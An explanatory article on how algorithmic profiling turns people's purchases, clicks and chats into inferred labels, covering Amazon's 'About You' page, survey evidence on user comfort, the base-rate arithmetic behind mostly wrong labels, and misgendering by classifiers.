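# User objections to algorithmic profiling: inferred demographics, interests and labels

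## How behaviour becomes a label

Algorithmic profiling is the automated use of records about a person to infer something else about them, such as their age, their income, their taste in films or a pregnancy. Online shops, social networks, advertising networks and banks do it, mostly to decide what to show each person, and a chat assistant may estimate whether a user is under 18. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data that evaluates personal aspects of an individual, such as economic situation, health, interests or behaviour.

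Many people do not mind being profiled, and some enjoy the result. Among those who object, some say the system got them wrong, while others say it correctly guessed something they had told nobody. Still others dislike being sorted at all, even accurately. How justified these objections are depends partly on what a system stores, what it guesses, and how often it guesses correctly.

### Declared, observed and inferred data

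Suppose a shopper, Ana, opens an account with an online store and enters her name, birth date and delivery address. These are declared data, because she stated them. Over the next month she orders infant formula, nappies and a crib, and the store's servers log each order and the pages she opened and left. These are observed data. The store's software then compares her orders with those of other customers and infers that she has recently had a baby. This is an inferred trait, because she never stated it and no log entry contains it. It becomes a label once the software files it under a category or phrase such as "new parent". Her profile is the stored declared, observed and inferred data that lead the store to treat her differently from the next customer.

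European regulators make the same distinction. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) separate data that people provide, data that a company observes (such as an app's record of someone's location) and data that it derives or infers (such as a credit score). The Working Party, through which the EU's data protection authorities then gave joint advice, called inferred data "new" personal data. Most of the new information comes from other people. A company looks for correlations in data about many individuals and then applies one to a particular person, drawing on what the Working Party called "the qualities of others who appear statistically similar". The label "Ana has a baby", for example, applies to Ana a pattern found among people who buy cribs.

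An inference can therefore fail in a way that the other data cannot. If Ana lied about her birth date, she at least knows of the error, and nobody disputes that she bought the crib. But the crib may be for her sister. Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026), in *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, describe a profiling system they built at the Tokyo company CyberAgent. In one example, their language model inferred from a baby registry purchase that the buyer had "recently celebrated a close friend or family member's childbirth", where a cruder rule would have labelled the buyer a new parent.

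### From a logged action to different treatment

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to file an independently audited description of how they profile consumers. Amazon (2026) filed its latest on 5 March. The official template requires a company to separate the data consumers provide from the data it observes, and to explain what it infers from them. The auditor assessed the description as of 6 January and gave it a "Positive (Unmodified)" opinion. In the public version, Amazon blacked out the auditor's name, the number of users and the share who consent to personalised advertising, and it gave no accuracy figures. The filing is therefore good evidence of how Amazon profiles consumers, but provides almost no evidence of how many it profiles or how often its inferences are wrong.

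Rules-based profiling is the simpler of the two methods Amazon describes. In the annex on advertising, Amazon (2026) explains that it defines an "audience", a group that advertisers can reach, and writes a rule for membership. Its example is an audience named "Favourite Streaming Genre, Comedy", for people who have streamed comedies on Prime Video, its video service, in the last 180 days. A device that streams one such title joins the audience, and Amazon may show it ads meant for that group when it later opens a store page with advertising space. The rule shows that somebody streamed a comedy, but not that comedy is their favourite genre. It also doesn't show who was watching, because Amazon assigns the device to the audience and a household may share a device.

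Companies use model-based profiling to infer traits that no single purchase can establish. For example, some Amazon customers have registered a luxury car with the store. Amazon feeds their order history, browsing history and account information into a model, which finds customers who have not registered a luxury car but behave like those who have. Advertisers call this group a lookalike audience. Amazon says it infers gender in the same way. It measures how closely a customer's purchases and searches correlate with those of customers whose gender it knows, and can then place the account in an audience such as "Males". Such models usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which an account gets the label. A lower cut-off labels more of the people who have the trait, but also more of those who lack it. Amazon does not publish its cut-offs.

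In its annex on the store, by contrast, Amazon (2026) states that the only thing it infers to personalise the store's content is which new products or services a customer might like, and that it keeps these profiles for no more than 13 months. This can be true alongside what Amazon says about advertising, because each statement covers one purpose. But a customer who read only the store's annex would not learn that Amazon may have inferred her gender for advertising. Amazon also replaces identifying details with codes before it builds advertising audiences, so that it can choose ads without connecting them to a name. This protects her identity but does not affect which ads reach her account.

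Many such models rely on numbers that have no names. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), which became the standard reference on the subject, gives an early and unusually transparent example. The study used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers, along with their demographic profiles and psychological test results. The Likes can be pictured as a table with a row for each person and a column for each Like, with a 1 wherever the person clicked it. According to the review *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, the researchers compressed 55,000 Likes into 100 components by singular value decomposition, a technique that finds the few numbers per person that best reproduce the full table. Nobody chose what the components stand for. The researchers then used them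 to predict named traits such as religion, ethnicity and political party. Current recommender systems hold similar lists of numbers for each user, often called embeddings or vectors, and an engineer can leave them unlabelled.

With language models, some profiling systems have recently gone back to describing people in words. Staff at a major Japanese bank used to read individual customers' transactions and write short descriptions by hand, but they could do this for only a handful of audiences. Mitsuhashi and colleagues installed a system there that now covers tens of millions of people. A language model first puts each merchant's name into plain terms, looking it up on the web where necessary. Software then finds payment patterns that many customers share. For each pattern, the model fills in a few fixed categories, such as occupation and whether the person has children. It also writes its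 own descriptions and scores each from 0 to 1 for how strongly it should apply to people with that pattern. Finally, the system groups similar descriptions under searchable tags, so that a marketer can type a request in ordinary language and get a list of customers.

The fixed categories resemble those advertisers have long used, but the free descriptions go well beyond them, with labels such as "education-focused parent of a school-age child". The model does not need to read any one customer's history to write these descriptions. It writes them for about 50,000 patterns that represent the whole customer base, and everyone who matches a pattern gets the descriptions written for it. One pattern involves a firm that offers housekeeping, babysitting and care for the elderly. Customers who pay the firm are labelled as busy dual-income parents, with a score of about 0.45, or as people easing the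 burden of caring for a relative, with about 0.25. Customers whom the firm pays are labelled as its employees, with about 0.50. These scores are not presented as true probabilities, but even the highest score for the paying customers is below one half.

### Treatment without a name

Stores often keep no explicit "new parent" label for customers like Ana. Meta's (2024) overview of its own profiling under the same law describes four steps for the Facebook and Instagram feeds. The company gathers the posts a person could see, then signals such as who posted each item and what the person has liked or shared before. Models predict how likely the person is to find each post relevant, and a score built from those predictions sets the order. PPC Land's *Meta's 2026 DMA report reveals WhatsApp ads* (2026) confirms that Meta still described the same sequence for advertising this March.

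No step in that sequence requires the trait to be named. If people who linger over posts about cribs also linger over posts about infant sleep, Ana will see posts about infant sleep. The trait shapes her behaviour, which shapes the score, which determines what she sees. Removing the field for gender or parenthood from the database would change little, because the behaviour still carries the information. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reviews earlier work by Weinsberg and colleagues showing that a recommender can infer gender from ratings alone. Named traits do enter through advertising, where advertisers on Meta's services can select an audience by age, gender, location or "predicted interests".

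Generative models do something similar, but less visibly. For *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2025), Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest asked OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o for fashion suggestions for a 25-year-old stock trader, and it recommended men's clothes. When they asked for travel advice for two users named Ali and Michael, it advised Ali to make sure his passport was valid for six months and to warn his bank so that it would not freeze his accounts. It advised Michael to organise his documents and avoid "any access issues". The answers plainly reflected a gender and a visa status that nobody had supplied.

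Users seldom see the inferences made about them. The Article 29 Working Party observed that profiling is "often invisible to the data subject". Users usually see only a consequence, such as a run of nappy adverts or a row of products under a heading like "Based on your purchase trends", an example Amazon gives. Companies sometimes show the label in an advertising settings page, a feature such as Amazon's "About You" page, or a yearly recap like Spotify's Wrapped. Otherwise, users have to infer the label from what they are shown. They may get it wrong, since an advertiser can also target someone with nappy adverts because of their postcode.

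### Why a mostly wrong label still pays

Suppose a store has 10,000 accounts, and 500 of them belong to people with some trait, such as having a new baby. That 5% is the base rate, the share who have the trait before anyone looks at individual evidence. Suppose also that 60% of people with the trait show some behaviour, while only 5% of the rest do. The behaviour looks like a strong signal because it is twelve times as common among people with the trait, so the store labels everyone who shows it.

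Sixty per cent of 500 is 300 correct labels. But 5% of the remaining 9,500 is 475, so the store labels 775 accounts and gets 300 of them right, or 39%. Most people who carry the label do not have a baby. Another 200 people who do have one carry no label. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(trait | behaviour) = (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

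(The two figures of 0.05 coincide by accident. In the products, one is the base rate and the other is the rate of false alarms.)

An advertiser that showed 775 adverts to accounts picked at random would reach about 39 new parents. Showing them to the labelled accounts reaches 300, nearly eight times as many. Unless the labelled audience costs about eight times as much per advert, the label is worth buying, and the advertiser has little reason to mind the 475 mistakes. To make the label right for most labelled accounts, the store would have to find a behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 3.2% of people without the trait but still catches 60% of those with it. Finding one might well cost the store more than it brings in.

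The rarity of the trait does most of the work here. Keep the signal exactly as it is, with 60% on one side and 5% on the other, and change only the base rate among the 10,000:

| Share with the trait | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share of labels that are right | Gain over picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 250 | 92% | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 300 | 475 | 39% | 7.7 times |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% | 10.8 times |

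As a trait gets rarer, a label for it becomes less reliable, but its advantage over chance grows. Life events, illnesses and minority identities are mostly rare, so a business can profit from labelling people with them even if the label is wrong nine times in ten. Commercial pressure alone may therefore not correct inaccurate profiles.

### How well systems predict traits

The figures most often quoted on this subject come from the 2013 study of Likes. Kosinski and colleagues reported that their model told gay from straight men in 88% of cases, African Americans from white Americans in 95%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. These percentages are AUC scores, which give the probability that the model correctly ranks two people picked at random, one from each group. They are not the share of people labelled correctly. A coin toss would score 50%. The baby signal above would score about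 78%, yet the label it produced was wrong for most of the people who received it.

Early results were more modest for traits that come in degrees. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between people. For personality, *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues in which the correlations with social media traces ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Predictions this accurate can improve an advertising campaign, but they are unreliable for any one person.

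How accurately language models can infer a trait from a shopping history depends heavily on the trait. Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested their method on the Amazon purchases of about 5,000 people who had also answered a survey about their lives. Their database of labels scored an AUC of 0.78 for a recent pregnancy and 0.74 for a new child, but 0.62 for diabetes, 0.53 for smoking and 0.52 for losing a job. It scored 0.57 for divorce, but the sample included only 63 divorced people and the margin of error included 0.5, the score expected by chance. Pregnancy and new children are plausibly easier to detect than divorce because they require particular products. Age estimates were off by nearly nine years on average. The researchers published no accuracy figures for the bank's own customers, whose payments may reveal more or less than Amazon orders do.

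Conversations reveal more. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that a filter had flagged for stating the writer's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model, to infer age bracket, gender and country from the rest. They scored its guesses on weighted F1, which combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true cases the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

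The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, where always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. For country and gender, half of the correct and stable guesses needed no more than the first 5% of a person's messages. Some of these guesses are easy, since someone who writes in Portuguese is probably from Brazil. The errors were also uneven across groups. The model correctly identified only half of the women, tending to treat technical questions as a sign of a man, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. The model, Llama-3.3, dates from 2024. The strongest systems of late 2026 would probably do better, though nobody has shown that they would make fewer errors of this kind.

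Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube records for 212 of the Indian participants, so they could compare these with the chat histories. Chat histories gave the best guesses of age (0.54), education (0.78) and vote (0.52). Google searches did best on income (0.62), and YouTube searches on religion (0.83). Google searches also did best on gender (0.90), but 174 of the 212 were men, so a program that always answered "man" would have scored about 0.74.

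A few sentences can be enough to infer where someone lives and how old they are. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a short post that complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout, crowds at the mall before the sunset prayer and the price of tea, and recalls coming home from school in 2010 to watch the Asian Games. The district points to Doha and the school memory to an age of roughly 28 to 33, though the writer states neither fact and shares nothing secret.

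Adverts can also reveal the profile behind them. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that off-the-shelf language models can infer people's private attributes from only the adverts they saw. Someone who never sees Ana's orders, but does see which adverts she gets across the web, could make a fair guess at what the store concluded about her.

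## The view that profiling is harmless or welcome

Some people who read their own labels laugh, some feel insulted, and many do both. Amazon customers reacted publicly in these ways in October 2026, after one of them found a page in her account that described her in plain English.

### Amazon's "About You" page

Amazon opened its "About You" page to US customers in May 2026, as Loupia (2026) reports in *A les fesses plates*. The page lets customers see and edit the details that shape their recommendations. Amazon said in its announcement that it personalises the store using customers' purchases, searches, saved lists, product reviews and conversations with Alexa for Shopping, its AI shopping assistant. The examples in the announcement are mild. A customer who tells the assistant about her cat's favourite foods may see treats in the same flavours, and one who keeps buying non-dairy milk may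 see other non-dairy groceries.

On Tuesday 6 October a customer found the page and posted a screenshot to the social network Threads, showing that Amazon had noted she "has flat buttocks". She suspected the note came from her having once bought a pair of "butt scrunch leggings". *Has No Friends* (Landymore, 2026) reports that she wrote she was "literally speechless" but conceded that the note "ain't wrong". The post had more than 1.5 million views within hours, according to *She Has a Flat Behind, He Has Skinny Legs* (Adelson, 2026), a Hebrew report for the Israeli news site ynet. The other entries on her page were ordinary. Amazon thought that she probably owned a Shark vacuum cleaner and had been preparing a second-birthday party themed on the children's cartoon *Bluey*.

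Other customers then looked up their own pages, and Adelson describes an informal contest for the most embarrassing note. Amazon had concluded that one person kept a "seasonal rotation of decorative goose outfits" and that another "cannot keep real plants alive". One woman's page listed her cats and noted that she treated them like her biological children before it mentioned a husband. Other notes were cruel. Amazon described one woman as a "fifty-year-old man" who "has no friends", and another customer as having a stomach "that hangs over their vagina". A customer whose page mentioned reading Kindle books on a phone in the shower responded, "I mean yes but wtf".

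The coverage split along the same lines. Foley (2026) reported the enjoyment in the headline, *Amazon's 'About You' section is quietly roasting users, and people love it*, but asked whether people had become desensitised to data collection. Landymore called the notes "downright insulting". The jokes and the outrage are not a fair sample of customers' opinions. People with a dull page had nothing to post, and people whose page mentioned an illness or a debt, if there were any, had good reason not to publish a screenshot. The posts that spread came mostly from people who were willing to let strangers read their notes, so the episode probably makes customers look more relaxed than they were. It is good evidence that some people enjoy being described this way, but not of how many do.

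Some of the notes may not be inferences. Amazon could not easily learn from purchases that somebody reads in the shower, or that a customer hasn't "worn a medium size in anything in years". Both sound like remarks from product reviews, which Amazon lists among its sources. If so, the customers had stated these things publicly to help other shoppers. The notes would then be easier to defend, because Amazon did little guessing, and some of the surprise would have come from seeing an old remark in a new place.

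Customers can delete entries they dislike. Arntz (2026), in *Amazon has an uncomfortably personal profile on you*, written for the security company Malwarebytes, explains that the customer opens a category such as "Home and Family" or "Brands", selects "Remove" beside the entry and confirms. Amazon does not require a reason. Arntz found no way to opt out of the guessing altogether. According to Amazon's March filing in the European Union, however, customers there can use a "Recommendation Preferences" setting to refuse all the inferences it draws to personalise the store's content.

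*Amazon keeps a secret list of guesses about you* (Komando, 2026) is an example of an untroubled response to profiling. Kim Komando, who writes a consumer technology column, laughed at the story and checked her own account. Its only entry listed her as a follower of the USC Trojans, the University of Southern California's sports teams. She is an Arizona State University graduate who had bought Trojans merchandise for her son. She treated the profile as a record with careless mistakes to correct, telling readers how to remove a wrong trait and suggesting that they add real details, such as their shoe size, because better information would produce fewer odd guesses.

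Arntz looked at the same page and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Arntz argues that customers should not have to correct a profile "they never deliberately filled out", and that buying a product does not amount to volunteering everything a retailer can infer from it. The two writers agree on the facts, including the problem with gifts, but disagree about who is responsible for preventing the mistake.

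### How many people are comfortable

Pew Research Center's *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* avoids the problem of self-selected screenshots. In September 2018 Pew began a survey of 963 Facebook users, chosen to represent adult users in the United States. It directed them to their "Your ad preferences" page, where Facebook listed the interests and traits it had attached to them for advertisers, and asked what they thought. Until then, 74% had not known that the list existed.

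Facebook had listed categories for 88% of users, and a third of all users had 21 or more. When asked whether the list reflected their interests, 59% of users called it very or somewhat accurate and 27% called it inaccurate. But 51% were not comfortable with the company creating such a list, while 31% were somewhat comfortable and 5% were very comfortable.

Pew also reported that discomfort was far more common among people who thought their list was wrong, at 78%, than among those who thought it was right, at 48%. At first sight this supports the relaxed view, since better guesses would seem to mean happier users. But far more people thought their list was right. Forty-eight per cent of the 59% comes to about 28% of all users, and 78% of the 27% comes to about 21%. More than half of the uncomfortable users therefore had no quarrel with the accuracy of the list. (The survey took place once,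 so it cannot show whether accuracy made anyone more comfortable. People who already disliked Facebook may have judged their lists more harshly.)

People who consider profiling harmless can fairly point out that over a third of Facebook users, a large minority, did not mind their list after seeing it. This figure is more informative than the number who used Facebook without complaint, because three-quarters of users had not known the list existed.

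Users already had a fairly good idea of what companies could infer about them. In a separate Pew survey of American social media users a few months earlier, 84% thought it would be easy for the platforms to work out their race or ethnicity, and 71% thought the same of their politics. Facebook users were surprised that the site had recorded its inferences where they could read them. When they looked, 73% of those with a political label said it was accurate. Self-described moderates were the most likely to reject their label, at 36%, compared with 20% of liberals and 25% of conservatives.

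These results are eight years old and concern a list of categories for advertisers, whereas Amazon's notes are written in sentences. A respondent who did not mind finding "pets" in a list of interests might feel differently about a remark on how she treats her cats.

### The case for letting systems guess

Users who don't mind being profiled have better arguments than indifference. The simplest is that a profile is a machine's guess. An insult ordinarily hurts because a person has looked at someone and formed a low opinion. Nobody at Amazon looked at the woman in the leggings or thinks less of her. Software processed her records along with those of many other customers and produced a phrase. On this view, she has no more reason to feel judged than someone who dislikes the number on her bathroom scales.

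The argument that no human holds these opinions is a good reply to people who feel watched by a disapproving stranger. It is less reassuring to someone who shares an Amazon account with a partner or teenage child, either of whom can open the page and see the guesses. It also doesn't answer complaints about how the guesses are used. A guess that a customer owns a robot vacuum leads to an advert for filters, but a chat assistant that wrongly guesses an adult is under 18 may restrict what it will discuss with her. The argument is strongest where the guess only determines which products are shown.

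There the second argument takes over, which is that guessing improves the service. Take the imaginary store from the previous section, where 300 of the 775 accounts labelled "new parent" really did belong to new parents. Suppose that a useful suggestion is worth some amount to a shopper and that a useless one costs her a moment's irritation. Across those 775 accounts, the suggestions do more good than harm whenever

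(value of a useful suggestion) / (cost of a useless one) > 475 / 300 ≈ 1.6

Most people would probably accept that trade for nappies. Scrolling past an irrelevant product takes a second, and finding the right size at a good price may save several minutes. Even for a trait that 1% of customers have, the same signal produced 495 wrong labels for every 60 right ones, so a useful suggestion needs to be worth only a little over eight times the irritation of a wrong one. Users can therefore rationally welcome a system whose labels are mostly wrong.

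The calculation works only if a wrong guess does little harm, and for some traits it plainly does a lot. Nappy adverts sent to a woman who has just miscarried do far more than waste a second of her time. The calculation also adds up gains and losses across different people, so one shopper's convenience offsets another's distress. A defender can answer that companies should leave sensitive traits alone and go on guessing who wants a vacuum cleaner. That position is reasonable, but anyone who takes it accepts that profiling is harmless only for some traits, and shoppers have little say over which ones a company picks.

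Guesses also don't always improve the service. A shopper who also sells on Amazon complained in *"About You" section (beta) in your Amazon Buyer account*, a thread on the forum Sellers Ask Sellers, that the page treated a single purchase, perhaps made because of a discount, as a sign that she "prefers" the brand. She had noticed that her searches showed more products from recently purchased brands, ahead of brands she had bought for years. She has an interest as a seller, because she believes Amazon uses these supposed preferences to hide rival brands from shoppers, but her complaint as a shopper does not depend on that. If a wrong guess pushes better products down the page, she may never see what she missed, and the harm is greater than the irritation in the formula above.

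Shopkeepers have always made guesses about their customers, too. A grocer who sees a regular customer buy baby food will ask after the baby, and most customers would think him friendly. Rajiv Mehta, the vice president in charge of Amazon's shopping assistant, made a similar comparison when he likened it to "an expert personal shopper who already knows you". If the grocer does nothing wrong, defenders of profiling ask, what changes when software does the same thing for many more people?

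One difference is that the software has more information about the customer than the grocer did. Amazon says that conversations and preferences carry over in both directions between its store and its Echo speakers. In one of its examples, a customer researches detergent for her Bosch dishwasher with the assistant on a kitchen device. When she later types an error code into the store's search bar, the assistant already has the dishwasher's make on record. Many people would welcome this convenience, but the grocer never heard what his customers discussed in their kitchens. A live-in servant is a closer comparison, and households with servants worried a good deal about what the servants knew.

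Shopkeepers and profiling systems also differ in tact, which was central to the About You episode. A good tailor notices a customer's flat buttocks, cuts the trousers accordingly and says nothing. Amazon's recommendations worked in much the same way for years. The company then built a page showing customers the guesses behind the recommendations, and it was the page that offended people. Defenders of profiling can fairly point out that the guesses did not become more intrusive in October, when customers first read them. If a company responded only by being more discreet, it would satisfy the people who disliked the wording but leave everybody knowing less about how they are profiled. Amazon could instead keep the page and write "prefers leggings with a shaped seat", which would be just as useful for shopping. The defence that shopkeepers have always guessed seems to fit that label better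 than the one Amazon wrote.

There is also a moral argument that anyone may draw conclusions from facts they properly hold, whether or not those conclusions are useful or kind.

### Learning about oneself from a profile

Some users value a profile because they find it interesting, not only because it improves their shopping. For *The Algorithmic Crystal*, Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 users of TikTok, a video app that fills its main feed largely by predicting what each viewer will watch. The users described seeing themselves in the feed. The researchers compared it to a crystal because the reflection had many facets and changed as the person did. Someone might find her Korean cooking, her anxiety and her taste for carpentry videos side by side, though no friend knew about all three. Users also recognised parts of themselves in the strangers who made the videos.

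An ordinary label such as "woman, 25 to 34, interested in cooking" fits millions of people and tells the user nothing new about herself. A feed that responds to small differences in attention can show her a pattern she had not put into words. Some TikTok users credit the feed with helping them realise that they were gay or bisexual, and they welcomed the inference because it went beyond what they had declared.

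Twenty-four interviews can show that people experience a feed in this way, but not how common the experience is or whether the self they see is accurate. Even with more interviews, accuracy would be hard to judge, because TikTok learns partly from what people linger over, and people linger over things they would rather not care about. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. A man who keeps watching videos of strangers quarrelling in car parks has the first kind of desire, but he may wish he did not. If he takes the feed as a picture of who he is, he gives that desire more weight than he would on reflection.

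The feed also helps create the interests it reflects. Suppose a TikTok user watches two videos about long-distance running out of idle curiosity. The system offers her ten more, she watches four, and a month later running fills a tenth of her feed and she has bought running shoes. TikTok has probably partly discovered her interest and partly produced it. Friends and teachers influence people in similar ways without anyone calling the result inauthentic. It matters more whether she could have developed other interests instead, which depends on how much else the system kept showing her. People can judge a friend's influence partly by knowing the friend, but few users can tell which of their interests the feed detected and which it encouraged.

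Yearly recaps turn the profile into entertainment. Spotify, the music streaming service, publishes one called Wrapped each December, and in 2025 it told users their "listening age". Spotify found the five-year span of release years that a person listened to more than others of the same age did, and assumed the person was between about 16 and 21 when that music came out. A 22-year-old with an unusual fondness for songs from 1976 to 1980 would be treated as born around 1960 and get a listening age in the mid-sixties. This could happen even if they played mostly new releases, because the method looks for the period in which they differ most from their peers.

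The label is absurd as a statement about age, and Spotify already asks users for their birth dates. People shared it, often because it was absurd. Wrong labels evidently do not bother people much when everyone understands that the label is a game and has no consequences. Users also choose whether to post it. The Amazon notes had some of these features, which may be why so many people laughed at them, but Amazon did not write them as jokes and uses the page's contents to decide what to recommend. That people enjoy Wrapped is weak evidence that they are comfortable with the larger profile Spotify uses to select music and adverts.

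### Acceptance or resignation

The most serious challenge to this view is that people who appear content may have given up. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation*, define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control the information companies hold about them but feel unable to do so. They regard it as a rational response, because a person who believes that refusing will not work has little reason to spend an evening changing settings. They also argue that companies encourage the feeling, partly through reassurance and impenetrable jargon.

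An earlier survey of 1,506 American adults supports this. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) tested the industry's claim that people knowingly exchange data for benefits. They classed 58% of the sample as resigned, meaning that these people agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. They also asked respondents about almost exactly the defence given above, that it is acceptable for a store to use its information to create a picture of the customer that improves the service, and 55% disagreed.

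In Pew's 2023 survey *How Americans View Data Privacy*, 73% of adults still felt that they had little or no control over what companies do with their data, and 61% doubted that anything they did would make much difference. Neither figure is specific to inferred traits, but people who expect to lose control of their data have little reason to contest what companies infer from it.

Resignation can sound cheerful, as when Komando tells readers that "You can't stop the note-taking". On Draper and Turow's account, About You could itself be an example of soothing reassurance, since customers who delete an unflattering note may feel in charge while Amazon keeps guessing about them. That seems too harsh as a general verdict, because Amazon offers to stop using the details that a customer removes, which is a real benefit if it works. But the purchase behind a deleted note stays on record and can still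 affect recommendations.

The theory can also be taken too far. If every complaint counts as opposition and all indifference counts as suppressed opposition, no behaviour could show that somebody is content. The 2015 definition has some of this problem, because agreeing with two survey statements does not establish how strongly a person holds either. She may want control and accept that she has little, yet not care very much.

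To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to know what people know about profiling, what they want, and what they would do if refusing were easy and they believed it would work.

| | Knows about the profile | Wants to limit it | Likely response to an easy refusal that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content user | Yes | No | Leaves profiling on |
| Resigned user | Yes | Yes, but expects to fail | Refuses, once convinced |
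| Unaware user | No | Has not considered it | Depends on what she learns |

Pew's survey showed people the list before asking how they felt about it, and 36% of all users said they were comfortable. This is the best single piece of evidence that some users really accept profiling. However, Pew did not ask the same people whether they thought they could change anything, so some of the 36% may only have been resigned to it.

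In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and users could refuse with one tap. In the first weeks the analytics company Flurry found that only about 12% of users worldwide agreed, though the share later rose. Most of these users had used the same apps for years without protest, so their earlier silence can hardly have meant consent. The result applies only loosely to profiling, because Apple's question used the word "track", which few people like. A customer might refuse to let a weather app track her across the internet and still be happy for Amazon to remember that she bought a dishwasher.

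A store could test more closely whether customers are content with profiling or resigned to it. It could offer one random group a single button that stops it from inferring personal traits, and offer a second group the same button with a demonstration of how their recommendations would change. Customers who are content would mostly ignore both offers. Resigned customers would tend to ignore the first, doubting that the button did anything, and accept the second. If many more people in the second group accepted, that would point to resignation, although the demonstration might also alarm some people who had been content. A third group that saw the demonstration before answering questions about their comfort would help to measure that effect. Following everyone for a few months would also be worthwhile, because customers who turned profiling back on after their recommendations got worse would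 give stronger evidence that they prefer the service than a survey answer could.

Companies already hold some of the answer, including the consent figure that Amazon blacked out of its EU filing.

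## The objection that the label is wrong

Komando could laugh at being taken for a USC Trojans fan because the mistake did her no harm and she knew how to remove it. Less fortunate users complain that a company has them wrong, treats them according to the mistake and ignores behavior that contradicts it. These users don't necessarily object to profiling in general. They may want a store to know their tastes and be annoyed that it keeps catering to someone else's.

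### How true records produce false labels

Mislabelling, which means giving a user a label that is false of them, usually starts with a true record, like the crib bought for a sister. To infer an interest in astronomy from an order for a telescope, a store's software has to assume that the account holder placed the order, that the buyer will use the telescope, and that one purchase is a sign of more to come. Each of these assumptions can fail in ordinary life. A father buys the telescope for his daughter. A woman reads about bipolar disorder for a week because a friend has just been diagnosed with it. Three flatmates share a streaming account, and its profile shows an interest in horror films, ballet and motor racing, though none of them likes all three. A man buys a black suit for a funeral and has no interest in buying another.

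Interests that have ended are harder to handle, because the label was once true. Many systems make each action count for less as it gets older, and a common way to do this is to give it a half-life:

weight of an action = 2^(−age of the action / half-life)

Suppose a woman looks at 20 wedding dresses in March and marries in June. With a half-life of 30 days, those 20 views count for about 0.3 of a view by September, 180 days later, and the dresses disappear from her recommendations. With a half-life of 180 days, they still count for 10. The shorter half-life works for her but not for a customer who looks at ski equipment only in January. By the following winter, the skier's visits would count for about a four-thousandth of their original weight. A store can set a different half-life for each kind of product if it knows how long such an interest usually lasts. It will then be wrong about people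 whose interests don't follow the usual course, such as a bride who cancels the wedding in April.

Users often try to correct a label by ignoring whatever it brings them, but they can do this for months without giving a company much reason to drop the label. Suppose a store is 90% confident that a customer is a new parent, and that new parents click on 1% of nappy adverts while everyone else clicks on 0.5%. If the customer ignores 100 of these adverts, the store's confidence should, by Bayes' rule, fall only to about 84%, because new parents also ignore nearly all nappy adverts. If she then clicks on one out of curiosity, the store's confidence rises above 90% again.

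### Comparing a label with oneself

In *I Have a Narrow Thought Process*, Rader, Hautea and Munasinghe (2020) asked people to look at the interests Facebook and Google had inferred about them and explain where these might have come from. People tended to look for something they remembered doing, and they struggled to account for an interest that did not fit their picture of themselves.

People sensibly search their memory for the source of a label, but this often fails because many labels depend on what other people did. A man who has never looked at anything to do with horses may be labeled "equestrian" because he buys the same boots and reads the same local newspaper as people who ride. Finding nothing in his past that explains the label, he may conclude that it is random or that somebody is spying on him. A notice that the label is "based on your activity" would be accurate but would not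 help him understand it.

Users can also be wrong about their own habits, such as how much they drink or gamble. A woman who thinks of herself as a light drinker might reject a label that her receipts support. Some of the Facebook users who told Pew that their list was inaccurate may therefore have been mistaken. Users are unlikely to be wrong about how many children they have, and most people would accept a user's own answer about gender as final.

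### Inferred gender

Twitter, now called X, guessed users' gender from their activity. In a pilot online survey of 109 users, Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues (2021, *A little bird told me your gender*) found that the company had misgendered 19% of them. With a sample this small, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 12% to 27%, and people who answer a survey about gender may differ from other users.

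A companion paper, *Gendering algorithms in social media* (2021), reports that Twitter misgendered 8% of the straight men, 16% of the straight women and 25% of the gay men. These groups were even smaller, and the researchers did not claim a correlation. Still, the pattern would be expected, because a classifier learns what most men and most women do, and most of the men it learns from are straight. A man who follows accounts that are more popular with women is therefore more likely to be mislabelled. The language model that Zaman and Garimella tested made a similar mistake about women who asked technical questions.

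Some errors come from the categories themselves. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out that the classifiers offer only male and female. Any label they give a non-binary user is therefore wrong, however much data they have about that person. If 1% of users are non-binary, a classifier can be 99% accurate overall while mislabelling every non-binary user. Developers will not find the problem if their test data also sort everyone into men and women.

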